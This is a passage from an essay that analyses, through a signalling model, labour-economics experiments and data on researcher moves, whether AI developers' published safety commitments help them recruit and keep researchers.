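### Why a sincere company may choose vague text

Precise text has a downside for sincere companies too, because a rule that a company wrote before it understood a model will sometimes force the company to wait for no good reason. If a sincere company expects to lose 10 from these delays, it gains 50 − 10 = 40 from precise text. It would gain only 20 from vague text, because job seekers couldn't tell it apart from the insincere companies, so it chooses precise text.

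If the company expects the delays to cost 35, precise text leaves it with only 15, so it does better with vague text, which yields 20. Vague text becomes the better choice once the expected cost of delays exceeds 30. So vagueness alone doesn't prove that a company is insincere, and Karnofsky makes his own case for flexible wording.

Vague text can still count slightly against a company. Suppose half of the sincere companies expect delays costing 10 and the other half expect delays costing 40. Those expecting the smaller cost choose precise text. If all the insincere companies kept making vague promises, only 25% of the companies making them would be sincere, and a vague promise would be worth 12.5. Imitation costs 15, so some insincere companies stop making vague promises, until the sincere share rises to 30% and the promise is worth exactly 15. A job seeker who reads a vague promise should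 therefore lower their estimate that the company is sincere from 40% to 30%.

Spence describes a similar difficulty, in which applicants can obtain only one unit of education or three. One unit would not distinguish the productive applicants, and three would not be worthwhile for them. A company with expensive delays has the same problem if it can choose between only two texts, but in practice it can look for wording in between. In the example, staff need to recognise only two-thirds of breaches to deter every insincere company, since 0.5 × 2/3 × 150 = 50. A sincere company would prefer wording that achieves this to vague text if the resulting delays cost less than 30. For instance, it could promise to publish its test results before each release without fixing in advance which results would stop the release.

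### What happens when the penalty shrinks

Suppose that the company loses 100 instead of 150 from a recognised breach. The expected loss from imitating precise text is now 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. This is less than the 50 that full belief is worth, so some insincere companies will try it.

They can't all do so. If every insincere company made the precise promise, job seekers' belief would fall to 40% and the promise would be worth only 20, far below its cost. Imitation spreads until the promise is worth exactly 45, which happens when job seekers are 90% sure that a company making it is sincere. If each insincere company imitates with probability x, then:

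0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6x) = 0.9

This gives x ≈ 0.074, so an insincere company imitates about 7% of the time. The promise is still strong evidence, though no longer conclusive.

The same calculation works for other penalties:

| Text | Cost of a recognised breach | Expected cost of imitation | How often insincere companies imitate | Chance that a company making the promise is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
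| Precise | 150 | 67.5 | Never | 100% |
| Precise | 100 | 45 | About 7% of the time | 90% |
| Precise | 75 | 33.75 | About 32% of the time | 67.5% |
| Precise | 40 | 18 | Always | 40% |
| Vague | 150 | 15 | Always | 40% |

A precise promise deters every insincere company only if the penalty is above about 111. If the penalty is below about 44, job seekers learn as little from a precise promise as from a vague one.

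The row for 75 could describe a company that withdraws a promise shortly before it comes due. Staff may be less angry about an open change of policy than about a secret breach. If they punish the change half as severely, an insincere company can make a precise promise, benefit from it in hiring, and rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient. Sincere companies also revise their promises, so it is harder for staff to know how severely to react.

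### Where the assumptions may fail

The example assumes that all staff care equally about safety. Suppose instead that only half of them care about it, so that full belief is worth 25 and a recognised breach costs 75. Insincere companies still avoid the precise promise, which would cost them 33.75, and copy the vague one, which costs 7.5 and brings in 10. But a sincere company now switches to the vague promise once it expects delays to cost more than 15, rather than 30. Precise promises should therefore be rarer at companies with few safety-minded staff, even if the leaders are equally sincere. Some talented researchers may also dislike a promise to pause, which would further reduce its benefit.

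Job seekers may also mistake a vague promise for a firm one, in which case an insincere company gains 50 against an expected loss of 15. Something like this may have happened with the promise to pause in Anthropic's first RSP. Misreading can also hurt sincere companies. If staff wrongly accused them of breaking vague promises as often as they caught insincere companies doing so, a sincere company would also lose 15 by using vague text, and most of the benefit would disappear.

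Some job seekers know much more about a company than others. Kurlat and Scheuer (2017), in *Signaling to Experts*, study a similar difference among employers, using a version of Spence's model in which employers have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, and some are better informed than others. A candidate with friends at the company can ask whether it delayed its last release because of a failed test, and so needs the published promise less. A student applying from another country may have little information besides the promise.

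The penalty of 150 also depends on many people acting. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a salary and probably changes nothing, so each may wait for others to act first. If too few act, the penalty could fall to 40 or below, and insincere companies can then copy even precise promises at a profit.

Employees may have nowhere better to go if they distrust every frontier developer equally. This probably weakens the penalty for breaking a promise more than the reward for making one. Before signing, a strong candidate may have several offers and can favour the company that seems most careful. Two years later, the company has already had the hiring benefit, and the same person may still be waiting for shares granted as pay to vest, which they would usually lose by leaving.

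The example also assumes that an insincere company always breaks its promise, though keeping it would sometimes be in the company's interest. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals that it won't abuse an advantage in AI, distinguishes two ways to make a commitment credible. A government can convince others that it doesn't want to break its word, or it can arrange matters so that doing so would not be in its interest.

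A safety promise can work in the second way if breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose that keeping a precise promise costs a company 80 when it comes due, and breaking it costs 0.9 × 150 = 135 on average. Even a company that doesn't care about safety will keep that promise. The expected cost of making it is 40, so if job seekers trust it fully, every company has a reason to make it. The promise no longer reveals which companies are sincere, but a researcher who cares more about conduct than motives is no worse off.

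### When every company has to publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework. Where such a law applies, a framework's existence reveals almost nothing about a company's attitude to safety, much as a qualification reveals little about an applicant when everyone has it. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) argues that a signal's meaning comes from how a community uses it, as well as from what it literally states. A framework could therefore become less informative without any change to its text, because every large competitor now has one.

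The contents can still be informative. The law "does not prescribe any particular standards" for them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of the bill. A company can therefore meet its duty to publish while promising very little, so job seekers can learn something from how much further a rival goes.

However, the law also affects what companies choose to promise. California's *SB 53* (2025) requires a developer to comply with its own framework, and *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reports that fines can reach $1 million per violation. In the example, one such fine would add at most 0.45 to the 67.5 that an insincere company expects to lose by imitating precise text. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill would have added only 4.5. If staff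 and candidates don't already deter a company, the fine probably won't either, though a public case could alert them to a breach.

Sincere companies may become more cautious too. If a precise rule turns out to be mistaken, ignoring it is now a legal problem as well as an embarrassment. The company can change the rule, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This burden is modest, and the justification gives staff an explanation to examine, but a legal department may well ask for looser wording from the start.

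The law could make vague promises somewhat more informative if it helped people recognise breaches. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But developers now have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and the law protects some employees who report violations. In the example, raising the share of vague breaches that staff recognise from 20% to more than about 27% would be enough to make the promise no longer worthwhile for some insincere companies.

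Companies can also make promises outside the document that the law requires, as Anthropic does in the RSP, which it now calls its "voluntary safety policy". Job seekers should probably give the voluntary document more weight, since Anthropic had more freedom over what to put in it. But the legal duty to comply covers the required framework and may not extend to a separate policy. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that sincerely makes a voluntary promise and later changes its mind would probably fall within that exception, so most of the penalty would have to come from its staff and the people it wants to hire.

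## What field experiments show about stated values and job seekers

The worked example was based on the assumptions that a good reputation helps a company hire and that a company loses staff when it breaks a promise. Researchers have tested similar assumptions in other industries, mostly with employers' claims about charity or the environment. They have found better evidence for the first than for the second.

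### What online workers gave up for a charitable employer

*Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (Burbano 2016) reports two experiments on workers who didn't know they were in an experiment. For the first, in June 2011, Burbano posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. She paid workers in the United States 25 cents to fill in a survey, supposedly to see whether they qualified for another task, which took about a minute and involved judging whether cells in a picture were malignant.

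While they waited to hear whether they qualified, some workers saw a message about the company's donations to charity. Burbano then asked everyone which payments between 0 and 30 cents they would accept for the picture task. She drew a payment at random, and only people who had said they would accept it could do the task. This gave them a reason to answer honestly, since someone who refused anything below 20 cents would get nothing if she drew 15.

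The 92 workers who saw no message wanted 15.8 cents on average, while the 342 who saw one wanted 14.0 cents, or about 12% less. The difference is weak evidence of an average effect, because chance alone would produce one that large more than one time in twenty.

Workers with perfect approval ratings from earlier jobs responded much more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium. Among workers with lower ratings, it made no detectable difference. If the pattern held for AI, it would matter a lot, since companies compete hardest for the best researchers. However, only about two dozen people in the group that saw no message had perfect ratings, so the size of the premium is uncertain.

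Burbano also asked the workers how they interpreted the message. About 46% agreed that it showed the employer was trustworthy, and 45% that it showed the employer would pay the promised bonus. Workers who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them well asked for less money, even after she accounted for their other reactions. Those who felt good about the donations did not ask for detectably less. These are correlations, as she points out, but they suggest that some people care about an employer's good works mainly as a clue to how it will treat them.

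Similarly, a candidate with no strong views on catastrophic risk might still prefer an AI company with a serious safety policy, expecting that a company that keeps its word to the public will also keep its word about pay. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, reasoned in the other direction when a lie about departing employees' equity led him to doubt the company's Charter.

### General messages and specific ones

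Workers in Burbano's experiment saw one of four messages, which differed in how closely the donations were linked to the job and in whether workers had a say in where the money went. All four appealed to a tradition of giving to the community. The messages less closely linked to the job said the company had given 1% of its profit to five charities in 2011 and would keep supporting nonprofits in 2012. The others promised 10 cents to a charity when the worker finished the task.

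| Message | Workers | Average lowest acceptable pay (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 15.8 |
| General, no vote on the charity | 87 | 13.3 |
| General, with a vote | 74 | 14.9 |
| 10 cents per task, charity picked at random | 87 | 14.2 |
| 10 cents per task, worker picks the charity | 94 | 13.5 |

The differences among the four messages are small enough to be due to chance. When the groups are combined, workers wanted about 14.0 cents after a general message and 13.8 cents after a promise tied to the task. A precise promise of 10 cents therefore did no better than a statement that the company would keep giving. However, the general messages also contained a figure and were less vague than much of the language in safety frameworks.

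The second experiment used a much vaguer message. In August 2013, Burbano worked with a real start-up that was advertising two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers. Some applicants, chosen at random, read that the company wanted to have "a positive impact on the broader community and on the environment" and hoped they would support its efforts to be socially responsible. The company didn't explain what those efforts were, and applicants couldn't have found out online.

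The applicants who read this message bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 average among the others. There are several reasons to doubt that the effect is this large. Only 79 people submitted bids, and a few very high ones pulled up the average of the group that saw no message. When Burbano left out extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics, the difference shrank to between $28 and $33. The message also mentioned excellent service to customers, which may itself have impressed some applicants. And despite the random assignment, 46% of the people who saw no message lived in the United States, against 26% of those who did, although adjusting for this and other characteristics left a difference of $49.

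The two experiments show that a message can affect what people ask for even when it gives them almost nothing to check. They don't show that vague messages work better than precise ones, since the sites, the jobs and the ways of measuring pay were all different. In the worked example, precision helped because it let staff recognise a breach. Burbano's workers had little use for that. The picture task was over in a minute, and the start-up hired only one person for each of its two jobs, so almost none of the bidders ever worked there.

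### What people earn at greener firms

Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, studied earnings in ordinary jobs rather than small online ones, using records of Sweden's private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They concentrated on men because the records include men's results on military enlistment tests, which measure both cognitive and other skills. To learn which work people consider green, they asked 300 people online to rate the environmental sustainability of 95 economic sectors.

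Men in the greenest fifth of sectors earned about 8% less than similar men in the same occupation in other sectors. The gap was about 13% in occupations that exist in almost every sector. It was about 5% among men who moved between greener and less green sectors, and nearly 10% among those who stayed in one kind of sector. Krueger and his co-authors treat 5% to 10% as the plausible range.

The researchers found little sign that easier jobs or better careers explained the low pay in greener sectors. People in these sectors were less likely to work short weeks and somewhat more likely to lose their jobs. Their pay rose faster with time at the company, but at that rate it would take more than twenty years to catch up. Some other feature of these sectors could still explain part of the gap. The ratings are also an imperfect guide to what the workers believed, because they came from an international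 group with an average age of 27 and date from four years after the wage records end.

For AI, comparisons between firms in the same industry are more relevant, since a researcher usually chooses between developers rather than between industries. Within an industry, people at the firm with the best environmental rating earned about 4% less than their peers. The difference fell to 1.6% when Krueger and colleagues followed the same workers over time. Workers may well value a greener employer, but a pay difference this small would not make it much easier for one AI company to outbid another.

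The gap also shrinks as pay rises, from about 16% among the lowest-paid to about 3% among the highest-paid. This fits poorly with Burbano's finding that the best workers gave up the most pay. It also fits poorly with an earlier version of the Swedish paper, in which Krüger, Metzger and Wu (2021) estimated the gap at about 10% and reported that it was larger for highly skilled workers. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because a highly skilled person can have a modest salary, but they leave it unclear whether people at the top of a profession are especially willing to accept lower pay for their principles.

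Job seekers in Brazil provide some evidence that education matters. *Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2023) tested their preferences for employers with good environmental, social and governance (ESG) practices. According to Colonnelli's summary of the project, people on the country's largest job platform rated invented job postings on a seven-point scale. They had a reason to answer honestly because they would then receive real postings that matched their preferences.

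*ESG Is the Most Polarizing Nonwage Amenity* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on average, the job seekers preferred employers with ESG practices. The preference was strongest among highly educated, white and politically liberal people, and opinions varied more between social groups than they did for any other nonwage benefit. Many AI researchers have advanced degrees, so they may resemble the group that cared most. But the job seekers only rated employers and didn't have to turn down an offer, which can be a large sacrifice.

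The Brazilian researchers also put their results into a model of the whole labour market. In the model, ESG made the market work better, partly because highly productive companies are often short of staff and are also more likely to say they intend to pursue ESG. Skilled workers received most of the benefit. Chicago Booth's *Skilled Workers Prefer Environmentally Conscious Companies* reports that ESG widened pay differences between people doing the same job by up to 4%. Good practices can therefore draw skilled people towards companies that make better use of them and pay them more, and need not make them cheaper to hire.

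### Scientists who accept less pay to do science

Scientists are a closer match for AI researchers than data-entry workers are. Many newly qualified biologists receive several job offers at once, so it is possible to compare what different employers would pay the same person. Among offers to the same biologist, those with more freedom to do science tend to come with lower pay. Comparing different biologists hides this trade-off, because the most able ones can get both more freedom and more money.

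Burbano cites this research as evidence that employers can pay scientists less by letting them do the kind of science they like. She also cites evidence that better-qualified scientists will give up more pay for the right to publish. OpenAI's policy of openness was, among other things, a promise that researchers could publish, so these findings suggest that Ilya Sutskever's 2016 remark about keeping OpenAI open "for recruitment purposes" made economic sense.

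A safety promise is probably less valuable to many candidates than the freedom to publish. Publishing helps a scientist's own career, while a promise to pause development mainly protects other people. Scientists also find out quickly if their employer blocks a paper, but a promise to pause may not apply for years, if ever, and the researcher may have left by then.

### How workers react to employers they distrust

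Workers can also respond badly to an employer's good deeds. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2021) ran a field experiment on prosocial incentives, such as an employer's donations to charity. They found that these incentives could backfire when the employer used them to get more work out of people. The damage was particularly large when the incentives depended on performance.

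In an earlier version of the paper, Cassar and Meier reported that cash bonuses, by contrast, increased effort when the Italian firm used them in the same way. People generally expect employers to offer money for selfish reasons, so a bonus probably doesn't change their opinion of the firm. The negative reaction to charitable incentives was strongest among workers who didn't care about the cause at all. Cassar and Meier attribute this to those workers treating the incentives purely as evidence about the firm.

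Burbano's promise to donate 10 cents per finished task was also tied to work, yet it did no visible harm, possibly because her workers only had to finish the task, so the donation didn't look like a way to push them harder. She also measured the pay workers asked for before they started, while Cassar and Meier measured how hard people worked.

The Italian result is a problem for any company that uses safety promises to recruit, because the promises may work best on candidates who don't think the company made them for that purpose. People who read Musk's email about the purpose of OpenAI's launch announcement, possibly including researchers with little interest in safety, may trust the next announcement less. The parallel is imperfect, because a safety policy isn't a reward for effort, and candidates may not mind that a company benefits from a promise it intends to keep.

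Some economists have also warned that social-responsibility programmes can lead workers to cheat more, perhaps because people who feel they have done some good allow themselves more leeway. An engineer at a company with a reputation for caution might similarly feel freer to skip a test, but that is a guess, and these experiments did not examine it.

The Swedish data give a rough measure of how much more a firm pays when its reputation suffers. Krueger and his co-authors found that earnings at the same firm were about 1.5% higher in years when an index of bad news about its environmental, social or governance record went up. The difference was about 1.9% when they compared the same worker across years. Firms may have had to pay more to keep people, but earnings include bonuses, and staff may have received extra money for the extra work that a scandal creates.

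This is a small penalty. In the worked example, a precise promise deterred every insincere company only if the loss from a recognised breach was more than twice the hiring benefit of full trust. The Swedish figures don't suggest a penalty that large, as the pay increase in bad years is smaller than the 5% to 10% gap between sectors. The comparison is crude, because the index counts many kinds of news, some of it presumably minor, and because higher pay doesn't capture the harm of losing good people. A frontier developer's open breach of a promise to pause would also be much more serious than what happens to most firms in an average bad year.

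### What carries over to AI researchers

The most obvious difference is pay. If the Swedish gap of about 3% among the highest-paid applied to a researcher earning $1 million a year, it would be about $30,000, which is unlikely to decide between two offers. OpenAI's early recruits may have given up far more. The pay figures that Greg Brockman sent Musk in 2016 imply that someone who left Google for OpenAI could have taken a cut of about 60%. People rarely seem to give up that much for a good cause alone, so anyone who did was either unusually committed or expected other rewards, such as brilliant colleagues and the freedom to publish.

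A small average pay sacrifice can come from a few unusually committed people. If one candidate in ten would take a 50% pay cut to work for a careful company and the other nine would take no cut, the average sacrifice is 5%, the bottom of the Swedish range. The large differences between groups in the Brazilian results suggest that it would be a mistake to treat all candidates as mildly interested in an employer's values.

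A safety commitment needn't lower an AI company's salaries to benefit it. If the company has more vacancies than there are safety-minded researchers to fill them, it has to pay enough to attract people who don't care about safety, and it will probably pay the safety-minded the same. The commitment would still bring it better candidates or more acceptances. High salaries at frontier developers therefore don't show that their researchers are indifferent to safety.

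An employer's values could matter more in AI work than they did in these experiments. Burbano distinguishes between jobs that are meaningful in themselves and jobs where only the setting is meaningful. A freelancer typing a list of blogs into a spreadsheet has no effect on whether the start-up helps the environment. An AI researcher who makes a model more capable may be adding to the danger that the company has promised to control, so the promise affects the consequences of their own work. A safety-minded researcher might therefore refuse a job that an environmentally minded accountant would take for slightly higher pay.

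AI researchers also know far more about what an employer is promising than the people in these studies did. Burbano's applicants had no way to judge a start-up's environmental goals, and the Swedish ratings rely on general impressions of whole industries. A researcher who has tried to break a model's safeguards can tell whether a proposed test is serious. A bare statement of good intentions will probably impress AI researchers less than it impressed the bidders on Elance, but they may give more credit to a detailed policy that a layperson would find unreadable.

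The effect of owning shares is harder to account for, because none of these experiments gave workers a stake in the employer's profits. The freelancers on Elance would have gained nothing if the start-up had dropped its environmental goals. An AI researcher with shares in their employer could gain a lot if the company breaks a promise and releases a profitable model sooner, and could lose a lot if a scandal lowers its value. Markov spoke out against OpenAI despite his stake in it, but others in his position may have kept quiet.

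## Whether safety promises have moved AI researchers between companies

Swedish pay records and experiments with freelancers give only indirect evidence of how AI researchers choose an employer. More direct evidence comes from researchers' statements about their own moves and from counts of moves between companies. Anthropic has gained many researchers from these moves, but its safety promises are only one possible reason.

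### What researchers said when they moved

The best-known example is Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control powerful future AI systems. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month, writing on X that he was excited "to continue the superalignment mission". Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, noted that the new job sounded almost identical to the old one. Lazzaro took this as a sign that a company's "demonstrated commitment to safety" might be starting to matter in hiring, alongside access to computer chips and pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million.

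Leike's move is weaker evidence about the effect of published promises. Both companies had a safety framework by then, so he couldn't have chosen between them by whether they had one. He also knew from running a team at OpenAI how the company treated safety work, which no outside candidate could learn from a document. His announcement listed the research his new team would do, rather than anything Anthropic had promised. A researcher can join a company for its safety work without having any opinion on whether it would actually pause development.

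Nicholas Carlini, who studies how attackers can fool AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that Google Brain, which he joined in 2018, had been by far the best place for open research, but that a lot had changed since, including Brain's merger into DeepMind. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration over how hard it had become to publish. Carlini had a safety reason for wanting to publish, because he thought the field had to make a lot of progress soon to avoid putting "everyone's safety and security at risk", and that no single organisation could manage it alone.

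The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a different kind of reason in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help write the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. He argued, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful thing he could do about risks he considers existential. Someone who reasons this way doesn't need to trust the company's promises much, and might even be more useful at a less careful company.

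*My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025) describes a physicist's move from a research post at Berkeley to Anthropic and then, after resigning in September 2025, to Google DeepMind. The physicist had switched to AI mostly because it seemed to offer young people more chances.

Public explanations like these probably overstate the importance of safety, since few people say publicly that they changed jobs for money. Even so, none of these four researchers cited a promise in a safety framework as their main reason for joining. The closest example is the former OpenAI employees' account of colleagues who turned down Google or Anthropic because they trusted OpenAI's nonprofit control.

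### The concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic

Many experienced safety researchers now work at Anthropic, whatever drew them there. In February 2026 Beth Barnes, who founded METR, listed 30 of them from memory in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky's post about Anthropic's new framework. Twenty-one had several years' experience on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. Barnes expected to be wrong about two or so, and thought there were probably about 30 more whose cases were less clear. One of Anthropic's critics guessed that almost half of all AI safety talent worked there.

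Barnes was answering a suggestion that METR had drawn too many people away from other safety work, so she had some reason to emphasise how many Anthropic had taken. But she gave names, which anyone can check. The guess of almost half is much less reliable because it depends on who counts as a safety researcher. The critic who made it left out people doing general post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, although companies sometimes call that work safety.

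The list shows where these people ended up, but not why. At least three of them, Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, helped found Anthropic, so they made its promises rather than responding to them. Several others joined well before the company published its first RSP in September 2023.

A concentration like this can also sustain itself. A young safety researcher who wants to learn from the most experienced people in the field has a reason to apply to Anthropic even if the company makes no more promises. Anthropic also trains some of its own recruits. In an advertisement for its AI safety research fellowship, it reports that more than 40% of the first group later joined full-time. Location matters too. Another participant in the discussion, replying to Barnes, thought that Google DeepMind had probably drawn some safety researchers away from the rest of the field, but that many people's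 preference for living in London offset this.

### Who stays and who leaves

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose database covers the careers of more than 650 million people. Of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023, 80% were still there two years later, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. The figure was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

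All of these people joined before Anthropic published its first framework, so the framework can't have attracted them, though it may have helped to keep them. Google DeepMind kept almost as large a share and had no framework until May 2024. Researchers can also stay for reasons other than loyalty. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict noncompete agreements and very high pay to keep them.

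SignalFire also found that, among engineers, a move from OpenAI to Anthropic was eight times as likely as a move in the opposite direction. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. SignalFire expected some of this imbalance because Anthropic was a popular new start-up and DeepMind had a larger team with many long-serving people. If the ratios are simple counts of moves, size alone could produce much of the imbalance, since a larger company has more engineers who might leave.

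SignalFire's 2026 report contains no retention figures for individual AI labs, but the British firm Zeki Data has compiled newer figures on hiring and departures. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Zeki used public information in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers, executives and interns. Of those who had left Google DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

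| Company | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure (Zeki) | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) | 152% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) | not reported |

Anthropic's 22 hires per departure overstates staff loyalty because fast growth inflates the figure. A company that doubles in size every year has many arrivals for each departure even if its staff are no happier than anyone else's. Combining Zeki's two measures gives a rough estimate of this effect. For every 100 people at the start of a year, Anthropic would have hired about 159 and lost 7, while OpenAI would have hired about 118 and lost 21. If OpenAI had grown as fast as Anthropic and still lost 21, it would have made about 8.4 hires per departure,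 which is above its actual 5.7 but far below Anthropic's 22.

So growth explains only part of the gap, and people do seem to leave Anthropic less often. The estimate is crude because the growth rates are averages over several years, while the ratios are for 2025. It also makes companies with many recent recruits look better at keeping staff, since new hires rarely quit within months of arriving.

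### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta set out to staff a new unit, Superintelligence Labs, by hiring from its rivals. According to OODA Loop, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made the offers himself to people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match the offers. He argued that doing so would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and said his employees were staying anyway.

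Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* (2026), an automatically compiled list of publicly reported moves between seven AI developers, has 41 entries up to late August 2026. Twenty-four are moves to Meta, mostly in June and July 2025, and the company hired all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. The list misses unreported moves, so it is only a rough guide.

Amodei had an interest in saying that his staff were loyal. If he was right, some of them turned down a lot of money, and they may have done so because they valued Anthropic's approach to safety. Their reasons may also have been purely financial, since an employee with unvested shares in a fast-growing private company may expect them to be worth more than Meta's offer. To tell these motives apart, one would need to know how people with few shares responded to similar offers.

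### Other reasons to choose an employer

Nolan interviewed three current and two former employees of Google DeepMind about why so many of their colleagues were leaving. They mentioned cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Safety wasn't among the reasons Nolan reported, even though Anthropic was the most common destination. The frustration over the race suggests that some people wanted to work for whichever company was ahead. Anthropic's more capable models may have attracted them more than any promise to hold back.

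Freedom to publish and to choose one's research also seems to matter. Nolan's article links DeepMind's loss of staff to tighter publication rules, including a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. One former engineer said that anyone who arrived before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, but "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This fits the earlier finding that scientists accept less pay for scientific freedom. However, DeepMind became more commercial while its rivals were growing rapidly, so it is hard to say how much the publication rules alone contributed to the departures.

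Computing power is a less convincing explanation. A researcher can't train a large model without it, but Google has an enormous amount and is still losing people.

Colleagues probably matter more than safety promises. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic in June 2026. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. All three moved months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, so that promise can't have attracted them. Some of DeepMind's most senior people left to found their own companies, including the chief scientist Jeff Dean and David Silver, who helped create its Go-playing programs. Such departures have little to do with choosing between employers' safety policies.

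### Meta and xAI

Few people would choose Meta for its caution, although it has published a safety framework. Yet almost as many people left DeepMind for Meta as for Anthropic, and Meta hired three people for each one it lost. This is some evidence that safety promises don't matter a great deal to most researchers. If they did, companies with poor reputations for caution should find it hard to hire.

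Meta's offers may have been huge partly because its reputation led researchers to demand extra pay to work there. But a company that is behind and in a hurry would also have to pay more, whatever people thought of its values. Meta's low retention rate, 64% according to SignalFire, doesn't show which explanation is right, because it may cover far more employees than AI researchers. In its latest report, SignalFire (2026) left Meta's AI lab out of a comparison because LinkedIn doesn't list it separately from the rest of the company.

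xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, recruited enough skilled people after its founding in 2023 to train frontier models, so a reputation for caution clearly isn't necessary for hiring. Keeping people has been harder. Axios (2026) noted a run of departures from xAI in February 2026, and TensorFeed, a less established news site, reported that none of the company's 11 co-founders remained by April. Founders leave companies for all sorts of reasons, however, and these departures alone don't show that staff objected to xAI's approach to safety.

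Meta and xAI's success in recruiting shows that most AI researchers don't insist on a careful employer, but a minority might. If safety-minded researchers mostly choose Anthropic while others go wherever the pay or projects are best, counts covering thousands of engineers would barely show it. Barnes's list of names, however, does seem to show this pattern, though Anthropic's safety work and colleagues could have attracted those researchers even without the company's promises.

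### How many researchers care, and whom they trust

Surveys suggest that only a small minority of AI researchers see severe risk as their main concern. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 4,260 people who had recently published AI research. Asked in summer 2024 what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk. Another 4% named alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will act in line with human values and remain under human control.

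These figures probably understate how many researchers safety promises might appeal to. Respondents could name only one main worry, and about 11% named malicious use, which can include the weapons and hacking that safety frameworks address. More than three-quarters of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so the results may not hold for staff at frontier developers. O'Donovan and colleagues also openly criticise the attention that existential risk receives, and they present the 3% figure as a corrective.

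A small minority could still matter to a company. If 3% of the 20,900 people in Zeki's data (about 630) had the same main worry, a developer that attracted most of them would have a large advantage in safety research. But it would have much less reason to expect a promise to pause would help it hire everyone else.

The best survey of trust in particular companies dates from autumn 2019, before Anthropic existed. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) asked 524 machine-learning researchers how far they trusted various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft did relatively well, and Facebook, now Meta, came last of the American ones. Six years after the survey, Meta was hiring dozens of leading researchers, so either its reputation had improved or distrust wasn't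 enough to stop people from working there.

Zhang and colleagues also asked what researchers would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in public. Saying this in a survey is easier than doing it, and a weapons project is a much clearer provocation than a loosely worded safety policy. Still, the answers show that a sizeable share of researchers considered some work a reason to leave.

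There doesn't seem to be a newer survey of which current developers AI researchers trust or would refuse to work for. One difficulty is finding enough respondents at each company. *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025), a survey of working conditions in the AI community, had enough respondents to compare only three companies, and the largest group, from Google DeepMind, had 67 people. DeepMind's scores were slightly better than other employers', but the difference could have been due to chance.

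### The dispute over who relied on Anthropic's promise

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, one critic replied to Karnofsky's post that many people had been relying on the commitment and "making career decisions on the basis of" it. If so, some researchers had taken or turned down jobs because of the promise.

Karnofsky guessed that there was at least some truth in this, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who had promised what and who had made important plans because of it. He couldn't recall coming across a case himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. He is married to one of the company's founders, and another commenter complained that hardly anyone in the discussion had mentioned the money Karnofsky stood to gain.

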